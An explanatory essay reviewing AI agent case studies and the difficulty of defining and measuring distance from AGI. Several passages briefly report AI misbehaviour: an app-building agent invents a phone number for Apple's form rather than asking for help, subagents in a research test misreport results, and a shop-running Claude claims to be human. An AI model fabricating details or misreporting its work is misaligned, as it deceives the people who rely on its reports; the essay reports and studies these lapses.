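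The agent wrote a breathing-exercise app, put a privacy policy online, filled in the forms and submitted everything in about 45 minutes. Apple approved the app ten days later. People had stepped in five times, four of them because of Apple's rules or a crash of the harness. The fifth was avoidable, because the agent had lost track of where to find the login details it had been given. Once it asked for help, it found a stored key and carried on.

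Although the task succeeded, the logs also showed that the agent had made up a phone number when Apple's form asked for one. It used a number reserved for fiction. It had earlier asked for help with the login details, so it could have asked for the phone number too. The researchers had told it that they would count avoidable requests for help, which may have led it to invent a number instead. An employer who sets a similar target could get the same result, and would need to read the logs to find out.

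The run cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app took only $25, and nearly all the rest went on checking whether Apple had finished its review. At first, the checks cost $35 an hour, which would have come to $8,400 over ten days. Without being told to, the agent then handed the checks to subagents (copies that work on part of a task) and shortened its notes, which cut the cost to $3 an hour. A simple timer could have done the checks for almost nothing, so the $25 is the better guide to what mass-produced apps would cost. Setting up the accounts and the computer took another $50 and eight hours of human work, but someone who published many apps would do this only once. Kapoor and colleagues warned Apple about the risk of spam four weeks before they published their findings.

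Apple approved the app even though its sound switch does nothing and its picture in the store has visible formatting errors, so approval was a low bar. Apple's reviewers also raised no substantive objections, so the case doesn't show whether the agent could have dealt with a rejection.

### Half a million lines with a million checks

A much larger success came from Bun, a widely used set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, used Claude to translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that Sumner set up four working copies of the code with 16 Claude agents on each. In about two days, the agents rewrote 535,496 lines of Zig, and each change went through two reviews meant to find fault with it before it was saved. None of the new code compiled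 at first, and Claude then spent about 12 hours fixing some 1,600 compiler errors.

The port took 11 days. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Sumner says he spent most of that time reading the agents' output for bugs and having Claude adjust the process that produced them. He could trust a change that added more than a million lines largely because Bun already had a test suite with a million assertions (individual checks of what the program does). The suite didn't depend on the programming language, so the same checks worked on both the old and new versions.

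Sumner has a stake in the story. He discloses in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) that Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and employs him, and that he had early access to Claude Fable 5. But outsiders can check part of his account. He says that Claude Code has run on the Rust version since 17 June and that hardly anyone noticed. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reports that he searched the copy of Claude Code on his computer and found a Bun version number newer than any public release. This supports the claim that Anthropic shipped the port in a product, but it doesn't show how easy the new code will be to maintain.

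The port was also unusually well suited to agents. The old program specified exactly what the new one should do, and a computer could check most of the result. Sumner judged whether the process was working. Few companies have a million checks ready for the software they want to change, and a new product has no old version to copy.

### Good engineering, rejected research

A later CRUX case, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), removed those advantages. It took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One question was how a language model's personality traits are organised and controlled (the Personas paper). The other was how to detect when the data fed to a model that works on tables have changed in character (the TabPFN paper, named after such a model). Agents running Claude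 Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw had six days, $3,000 of model use and rented graphics processors to answer each question and write a paper. An author of each original paper then reviewed the agent's version.

In this design, which Kirgis and colleagues call a shadow evaluation, the agent cannot look up the answer because nobody has published it. The design also avoids relying on ordinary peer review, which is inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of them. Relying on peer review would also let a developer submit many AI-written papers and announce only the ones that were accepted.

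Both reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers.

| | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer's overall score | 2 out of 6 | 1 out of 6 |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4 out of 5 | 5 out of 5 |
| Share of model budget spent | Just over a third | About 40% |
| References, agent's paper | 16 | 36 |
| References, original paper | 52 | 69 |

The agents handled the engineering well. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty GPU set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered the question beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The reviewers also thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and close to their own early approaches.

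The agents ran into trouble when an idea didn't work immediately. The Personas agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The TabPFN agent tried six approaches and dropped all of them within 14 hours, mostly after small tests on artificial data. It then argued that no such detector could exist. Its reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this "a huge leap", since a few failed attempts don't prove that something is impossible.

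More feedback didn't make the papers good enough to accept. The agents could get reviews of their drafts from a subagent and from outside AI tools, and the subagent never recommended acceptance. The AI reviews found many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, but listed the fatal ones beside minor ones. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither agent started again, although both had money and time left. Both papers also exceeded the nine-page limit, which alone would have disqualified them.

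The agents reported their results honestly and dropped attractive claims when the evidence contradicted them. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempt to trick the graders. Subagents misreported results five times, but the main agent caught each case.

### How far the two rejections generalise

Two rejections are a very small sample. An agent that could write an acceptable paper half the time would still fail both times in one case out of four. The logs strengthen the finding because the same kinds of failure appeared in both main runs and in two earlier pilots. Most of them appeared again when Kirgis and colleagues gave the TabPFN question to GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, its developer's own harness. That agent did find a real-world dataset, but it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, and had little left to test the best one properly.

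The reviewers were co-authors of the evaluation, knew that an AI had written the papers, and had already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. The findings about page limits and unspent budgets don't depend on the reviewers' judgement. For the findings that do, outsiders can read the published reviews and the logs of the Personas run to see whether the judgements seem fair.

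The helpers also gave the agents more help than a conference would. They extended the deadline by 24 hours and asked for a rewrite because the first versions were nearly unreadable. They worked around a fault in OpenClaw that crashed the agent's session. Their fix reset the session 14 times in one run and five in the other, and the agent lost some of its context each time. The run with five resets failed in much the same way as the run with 14, so the fault probably doesn't explain the rejections.

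A more serious objection is that these results may not hold for newer models. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) argues that almost all tests of research agents use models that are now out of date. It cites Terminal-Bench-Science, where Opus 4.8 scored 10%, GPT-5.6 Sol 22%, Claude Fable 5.1 53% and GPT-6 Astra 65%. The developers reported the last two scores themselves, though Artificial Analysis later measured 63% for Astra. A model that scores more than six times as high on scientific computing might also write a better paper.

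However, that benchmark's tasks, such as analysing data and running simulations, are closer to the engineering that Opus 4.8 had already managed in the CRUX runs, and don't test whether an agent recognises that its whole approach is failing. METR's finding that Claude Opus 5.5 is "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations is more relevant and suggests a smaller improvement. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their test with Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5. They also acknowledge that AI could greatly speed up research without doing open-ended projects alone, if people keep choosing the questions and agents do the engineering.

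### The shop run by Claude

An agent running a business has even less guidance about what success requires. In 2025, Anthropic and the evaluation company Andon Labs had Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first phase, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed the shop for about a month and lost money. Employees talked it into selling goods, especially tungsten cubes, far below cost. Anthropic later recounted that it also claimed at one point to be a human in a blue blazer.

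For the second phase, Anthropic used a newer model and made a second agent, "Seymour Cash", chief executive. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*, discounts fell by about 80%, giveaways fell by half and the shop became profitable, although serious weaknesses in the agents' autonomy remained. IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) points out that nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the newer model, because Anthropic changed the model, the instructions, the tools and the agents' roles at the same time.

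The customers were unusual for a shop. Anthropic's staff enjoyed manipulating the shopkeeper, which ordinary shoppers would do less often, but a dishonest customer with real money at stake could be more persistent. A profit made in one office is good evidence that the improved set-up could cope with these customers, but not much evidence that it could run a shop that has to pay rent and compete with others nearby.

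Simulated businesses are less realistic but put every model in the same position. The results depend heavily on the business. On Vending-Bench, which simulates a year of running a vending machine, some models build up substantial wealth. In CEO-Bench, built at Princeton University, an agent runs a fictional software company for 500 days. Only three models finished with more money than they started with, according to The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital*. Most went broke, and a simple set of fixed rules with no AI beat nearly all the models, which shows that the game was winnable without great business insight.

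### News answers and invented court cases

Once a product is public, outsiders can check it without the developer's help. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judge more than 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news. The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was the most common weakness, and 31% of answers had missing, misleading or wrong attributions. Major accuracy problems, such as outdated or invented details, appeared in 20%.

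An accurate answer could fail because it credited the wrong source, so the 45% is not the share of answers that were false. The broadcasters also have an interest in the result, since AI assistants compete with their websites and use their journalism. But they know their own reporting and can recognise a distorted quotation that a reader would miss. The answers date from mid-2025, so they come from older models, and their quality may depend as much on the assistant's search system as on the model.

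The study can give an error rate because it records the total number of answers the journalists checked. Most collections of AI failures have no such total. The researcher Damien Charlotin, for example, keeps a public database of court decisions about filings that contain material invented by AI, usually citations of cases that don't exist. It had passed 500 decisions by the end of 2025. The database shows that this failure keeps happening where mistakes can have serious consequences, and that both lawyers and people representing themselves submit such filings without checking them.

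The database can't show how often AI invents a citation, because nobody knows how many filings people prepared with AI. Its 500 cases would be 1% of 50,000 AI-assisted filings, but only 0.01% of 5 million. The count is also incomplete, because it includes only cases in which a court noticed a false citation and mentioned it in a decision. It leaves out false citations that lawyers removed before filing.

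The count can therefore rise even while models improve. If the number of AI-assisted filings triples while the share with an invented citation halves, the count still rises by 50%. Judges and opposing lawyers have also learned to look for such citations, which raises the count even if nothing else changes. To measure the trend, researchers could check every citation in a random sample of filings from each year and ask the lawyers whether they had used AI, though some would have good reason not to answer honestly.

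## Why distance from AGI is hard to define and measure

People often cite test scores and records of failures as evidence of how far models are from artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly defined as AI that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks. Measuring that distance requires an endpoint, a scale that places today's models relative to it, and a unit that stays the same size along the scale, and researchers disagree about all three.

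### Five endpoints

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as how well an agent achieves its goals across a wide range of environments. Their formula is

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*)

The sum covers every environment *μ* that a computer could simulate. *V* is the total reward, between 0 and 1, that the agent *π* can expect there. *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simple environments count most. An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, while one with a 20-bit description has about 1/1,000,000.

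Nobody can calculate this sum exactly, because no general method finds the shortest program for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that the measure is hard to turn into a practical test. The weights also depend on the programming language. If an environment takes 10 more bits to describe in another language, its weight falls about a thousandfold. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the focus on decisions in many environments but rejects using Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, to justify the weights. The formula also doesn't define a human-level score from which to measure distance.

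*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns prior knowledge and experience into new skills. If two systems start with similar knowledge, and one masters a game in 100 rounds while the other needs 10 million, the first is more intelligent by this definition. It is hard to check whether a frontier model started with similar knowledge, because outsiders don't know everything it was trained on. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra took 51.7% fewer actions per level than human solvers on average, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. That figure covers only learning during the game and leaves out the vast amount of text the model had already processed.

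OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* points out that this requires both breadth and autonomy. The definition doesn't specify whether "most" refers to jobs, hours or pay, and whether a system qualifies can change as AI spreads. Suppose "most" refers to pay, and employers pay $60 billion for computer work and $40 billion for physical work. An AI that outperforms people at all the computer work but none of the physical work covers 60% of the total. If competition then halves the price of computer work, the same AI covers only 43% ($30 billion out of $70 billion) and no longer meets the definition, even though its abilities haven't changed.

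OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly also considered a simpler threshold, an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues object that the iPhone earns billions without being generally intelligent.

Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI framework rates systems on how well they perform and how many kinds of task they can do. A "competent" AGI matches the median skilled adult on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and an "expert" AGI reaches the 90th percentile. Todd points out in *Do we already have AGI?* that the comparison is with skilled adults because employers don't hire people at random. But someone still has to decide what share of tasks counts as a wide range. A model at the 95th percentile on 70% of tasks and the 5th percentile on the rest is an expert AGI if 70% is enough, but otherwise it isn't even a competent one.

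Readers disagree even about how this framework rates current systems. Todd reports that it rates them as "emerging AGI", its lowest level, while *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports that it gives them no level of genuine AGI. Todd's account matches the framework's own labels, but the other reading is understandable, since "emerging" could easily mean "not there yet".

### GPT-5's ten scores

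A list of abilities is more precise than "a wide range of tasks". *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a list based on human cognition, and Hendrycks and colleagues had already scored two models on a list of this kind. They define AGI as AI whose mental skills are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. Their list has ten abilities, drawn from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying which scores on human ability tests tend to rise and fall together. Each ability contributes up to 10 points to a model's total score.

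| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

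The detailed results are even more uneven. Hendrycks and colleagues divide the ten abilities into 47 parts. GPT-5 got full marks on 21 and zero on 18. It did calculus and planned a trip with awkward constraints, but got no credit for remembering yesterday's conversation, avoiding hallucinations or keeping a beat.

These scores don't come from a fixed set of questions. The paper describes tasks and gives examples, and anyone can test a model and judge the results, so two graders may reach different totals. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that using an existing psychological theory helps because nobody can quietly drop an ability after seeing a model fail at it. It also finds the definition ambiguous about whether a model has to act on its own or only perform well when prompted.

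In August 2026, the official page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Todd expected GPT-5.4 in a good harness to do better, especially on memory, but doubted that it would reach 100% on every ability. GPT-5's score of 57% is therefore a poor estimate for the models of late 2026, which may have improved most on the abilities where GPT-5 scored zero.

### When one weakness should decide the total

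The arithmetic mean of GPT-5's ten scores is 57%. Because one of the scores is zero, the minimum is zero, and so is the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the scores' product. Depending on how the scores are combined, GPT-5 was either more than halfway to AGI or had made no progress towards it.

Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that a model could score 90% overall and still be severely limited because it can't store memories, and they recommend publishing the whole profile of scores. Reynolds's *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025) also criticises the equal weights. A model that scores 90% on speed earns 9 points toward AGI even if it can't retain anything from one session to the next.

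Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a compromise based on the generalised mean,

*M*_p = (average of *s*^p)^(1/p)

where *s* is the score on each ability. With *p* = 1 this is the arithmetic mean. As *p* falls, weak abilities pull the result down more. It approaches the geometric mean at *p* = 0 and becomes the still stricter harmonic mean at *p* = −1. Fourati averages the results over all values of *p* from −1 to 1, which gives 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4. (The paper starts from a total of 58% for GPT-5 instead of 57%, which makes little difference.)

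Fourati also tried raising GPT-5's memory storage score from 0% to 30% and leaving everything else unchanged. The last column of this table shows the results of applying the formulas to the original ten scores.

| Way of combining the scores | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | GPT-5 with 30% for memory storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 27% | 57% | 60% |
| Fourati's measure | 7% | 24% | about 54% |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 0% | about 54% |
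| Lowest score | 0% | 0% | 30% |

A modest improvement in one ability more than doubles Fourati's measure. Fourati considers this sensitivity an advantage, since fixing the worst weakness should matter most. But the measure is also sensitive to the tiny positive number that Fourati substitutes for zero, which can't be raised to a negative power. Because of this substitution, the paper gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16% instead of zero. If the substitute were 1%, the geometric mean would be 39% and Fourati's measure about 36%. No memory test is precise enough to justify one substitute over the other.

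Dividing the abilities more finely also reveals more zeros, which lower the score on a measure that penalizes weak parts heavily. GPT-5 scored 70% on reasoning overall but zero on one part of it, working out an unstated rule from feedback. When Fourati combines the parts with a weighted geometric mean, the reasoning score falls to 19%.

Fourati supports the 24% total by noting that it is closer than 58% to the scores of about 10% and 18% that two versions of GPT-5 got on ARC-AGI-2, a puzzle test. This is weak support because percentages on different tests don't share a common scale. By the same reasoning, GPT-5's near-perfect results in mathematics would support a much higher total.

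Whether a weakness should dominate an overall score depends on how well something else can make up for it. A deaf engineer might score zero on auditory processing, and a geometric mean would absurdly put her general intelligence at zero, even though text and captions can replace most of what she needs to hear at work. Memory is harder to replace. A lawyer who forgot every client overnight could still answer a legal question, but would need excellent notes to run a long case.

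Models use similar workarounds, such as notes and very long inputs. Hendrycks and colleagues call these "capability contortions" and argue that they use a lot of computing power and fail when a task requires days or weeks of accumulated context. Astra scored much lower on ARC-AGI-3 when it had to rely on its own notes, which partly supports their argument. But METR found that recent agents complete some tasks that take people a work week, which suggests that workarounds can be enough for quite long tasks, at least in software.

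An average reasonably summarizes a tool that people use for separate short tasks, because they can avoid whatever it does badly. For an agent that has to do a whole job alone, the weakest of the abilities that the job requires should count most. Researchers could also estimate *p* instead of choosing it. Demirer and colleagues used the same family of formulas to estimate how poorly AI work replaces human work. A similar study could limit an agent's memory by different amounts and measure how much less of a job it completes.

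### Points that are not equal steps

From GPT-4 (March 2023) to GPT-5 (August 2025), the arithmetic mean rose by 30 points, leaving it 43 short of 100%. Fourati's measure rose by 17 points, leaving it 76 short. If each continued at the same speed, the mean would reach 100% in early 2029 and Fourati's measure in mid-2036. Neither date is a sensible forecast, because the remaining points may be harder to gain.

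The Epoch Capabilities Index is based on a curve in which equal gains in capability multiply the odds of success by the same factor. Raising the success rate from 50% to 80% multiplies the odds by 4 (from 1:1 to 4:1), raising it from 80% to 95% multiplies them by about 4.8 (to 19:1), and raising it from 95% to 99% multiplies them by about 5.2 (to 99:1). Gains of 30, 15 and 4 percentage points therefore represent roughly similar gains in capability.

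The bottom of a test's scale depends on when the test was written. For Humanity's Last Exam, the organisers tried every question on leading models and rejected those that a model could answer (University of Sydney, 2026). When the exam came out in early 2025, GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1% and o1 8%. If a model can answer 900 out of 1,000 expert questions and the organisers remove those 900, the model scores zero on the rest, although its knowledge hasn't changed.

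Test designers have good reason to write questions that current models find hard, since easy questions don't separate the best models. But as a result, the distance from AGI will always look large on the newest test and almost nonexistent on an old, saturated one.

The gap can also narrow very quickly. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-5.5 dates from April 2026, and in September Astra scored 62.7% on the less favourable harness. If ARC-AGI-3 scores measured distance from AGI, models would have covered more than half of that distance in five months.

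The steps in work are also unequal, so models could meet 65% of Epoch AI's requirements without finishing any task to its standard for employees. METR's time horizons have a natural unit, hours of human work, but no agreed endpoint. A time horizon of one work week would have to double between five and six times to reach a year of work, and about 11 times to reach a 40-year career.

### The case that AGI has arrived

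In a 2026 comment in *Nature*, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego argued that current language models are AGI by reasonable standards. Johnson describes their reasoning in an article for the university.

The four researchers start from how we judge people, whom we credit with general intelligence even though everyone makes mistakes and nobody has mastered every field. They look for broad competence, with real depth in each area, and assess it at three levels of evidence. The first is ordinary literacy and conversation, the second is expert performance, such as gold medals at academic olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and the third is revolutionary discovery, which very few people achieve. They conclude that models have reached the first two levels, and that we don't require more than this of a person.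 In a Turing test reported in March 2025, judges identified GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, more often than they identified the actual people as human.

Chen and his co-authors answer several objections by comparing models with people. They argue that hallucinating doesn't rule out intelligence, because people have false memories. Nor does lacking a body, they say, because nobody doubted Stephen Hawking's intelligence when he communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. They add that companies may want perfect reliability or instant learning, but we don't demand these of a person before calling them intelligent.

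This argument is a good answer to anyone who thinks one silly mistake disproves general intelligence, but it is weaker where it relies on exams. In people, abilities tend to go together, so someone who wins a gold medal in mathematics can almost certainly learn a new job and remember last week's meeting. The same inference fails for GPT-5, which got full marks for mathematics and zero for storing memories. A gold medal is therefore much weaker evidence about a model's other abilities than about a person's.

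Ethan Mollick, who writes One Useful Thing, avoids part of this problem by using the term "jagged AGI". He means a system that is superhuman at enough tasks to change how people work, but unreliable enough at others that an expert has to know where it fails. The term describes the test results in this period well, but it drops the central requirement of most definitions, that a system match people at nearly everything.

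Company leaders have made bolder claims. When OpenAI launched Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era". At the same briefing he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026). Days earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term" and at best an irrelevant marketing term, according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared that AGI had arrived, according to Khaama Press' *Nvidia Chief*. OpenAI sells the model and Nvidia sells the chips, so their leaders' opinions add little to the test results.

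### The case against

Live Science reports that ARC Prize does not count Astra's near-perfect result on ARC-AGI-3 as proof of AGI, because the test's puzzles are closed and deterministic. This refusal carries some weight, since ARC Prize would attract a great deal of attention if its test had detected the first AGI.

Gary Marcus, who had objected that METR's chart ignores reliability, also disputed in September that Astra is AGI. He co-wrote *A Definition of AGI* with Hendrycks and others. The paper counts a model as AGI only if it scores 100%, which means mastering all ten abilities. They acknowledge that 100% describes a highly proficient person, not everyone with a college degree, so many educated adults would also fall short.

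Todd made a more specific case in early 2026, when he found models worse than almost all people at managing anything that takes more than a couple of days, navigating by sight, dealing with people who try to cheat them, and learning from experience over periods too long to fit in their inputs. Parts of this list are now out of date. Agents complete some week-long software tasks, and Claude's office shop made a profit despite customers who enjoyed manipulating it. Todd's point about learning from experience has held up better, because notes help a model look up what happened but don't necessarily make it more skilled.

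Evidence from paid work shows that models do not meet OpenAI's charter definition of AGI. In November, the best agent passed 41.3% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. The index excludes physical work and direct work with clients, so agents can presumably do a smaller share of work across the whole economy. An agent would also have to do the work at a competitive cost and without someone checking every result.

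### Disagreements about facts and about words

The *Nature* paper and Todd agree on many of the facts. Todd accepts that models are superhuman at some tasks, and the paper accepts that models make errors people find strange. They differ mainly in what they compare models with. The paper's test is whether a model has the kind of general competence an individual person has, while Todd's is whether it matches skilled people at nearly all cognitive tasks.

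*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post about the *Nature* comment, objects that the comment shifts from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as though they meant the same thing. A model could have general intelligence in the everyday sense without being the system OpenAI's charter describes. Whether a model counts as AGI therefore depends on which meaning the speaker has in mind.

| Meaning of "AGI" | Do the best models of late 2026 qualify? |
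|---|---|
| "Emerging AGI" on Google DeepMind's scale | Yes |
| General competence of the kind we credit to individuals | Yes, according to the *Nature* authors |
| "Competent AGI" on Google DeepMind's scale | Probably not, because of their weakest skills |
| Mastery of all ten of Hendrycks and colleagues' abilities | Very unlikely, but no newer score than GPT-5's 57% |
| Better than people at most economically valuable work | No |

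Some disagreements would remain even if everyone adopted the same definition of AGI. One is whether models lack ability or only the right software around them, called a harness. Todd thinks some of the gaps are in the models themselves, and adds that software nobody has built yet can't count toward AGI anyway. Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores show that a harness can close a large gap, though not necessarily every gap.

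Another factual question is whether an agent can learn a job. An employer could give an agent the same work for three months, correct its mistakes, and then compare it with a fresh copy of the same model on new tasks. If the experienced agent did no better, it would have learned nothing useful. If it did better, the employer could give its notes to another fresh copy to test whether they explained the improvement.

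The choice of words still has consequences. AGI was once a trigger in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, so declaring it could have changed what each company was entitled to. Brockman said in September that the trigger no longer applied. Todd worries that if people call today's models AGI and see life go on much as before, they may conclude that AGI was never a big deal and fail to prepare for systems that can do almost everything a person can.

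He recommends more precise milestones, such as AI that can do all of a leading laboratory's coding, or all of its research. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish AGI from systems that could matter just as much, including AI that can attack critical infrastructure and AI that can develop its successors without human help. Some of these could arrive before AGI. Business Standard reports that OpenAI considers Astra the first model to cross its "Critical" cybersecurity threshold. Astra still falls well short of the charter's definition of AGI. Distance from AGI is therefore a poor measure of how soon AI could become dangerous.

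### Forecasts move with the definition

Forecasts made in 2026 for the arrival of "AGI" differ by more than 20 years, partly because the forecasters were answering different questions. The Metaculus dates below come from its question list in late July. The others come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), based on a survey of its panel in April and May. Superforecasters are people whose past predictions have been unusually accurate.

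| Question | What the AI has to do | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | Pass a Turing test, do well on school-level mathematics and learn an old video game, among other tests | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | Pass a longer, adversarial Turing test and assemble a complicated model car, among other tests | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |
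| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |

The two Metaculus questions have about 1,800 and 1,900 forecasters on the same site, so the four-year difference between their forecasts probably comes mostly from the definitions. Building the model car also requires a robot, a separate obstacle that a purely cognitive definition of AGI would leave out.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked a different group of people, so the later dates can't be attributed to differences in definition alone. Its question is also much stricter. A model that outperformed top professionals in 95% of the occupations would still fail, so the date depends on the hardest occupation, just as a profile's total depends on its lowest score when the total is defined as the minimum.

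The condition "if before 2100" makes these dates earlier. The experts' median chance of AGI before 2100 was 80%. Someone who gives that chance and a conditional median of 2050 believes there is a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%), so the year by which they think AGI is more likely than not must be later. The institute's question also requires most of its panel to agree that AGI exists, so disagreement about what "AGI" means could delay the date even if the technology already existed.

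All four forecasts predate Astra's release, and the forecasters may have changed their minds since. Todd's own forecast avoids the word AGI. In early 2026 he put the chance of AI that can automate AI research before 2029 at about 25%. He suggests testing for this by asking whether progress would slow more if a laboratory stopped using its AI than if it fired all its human researchers.
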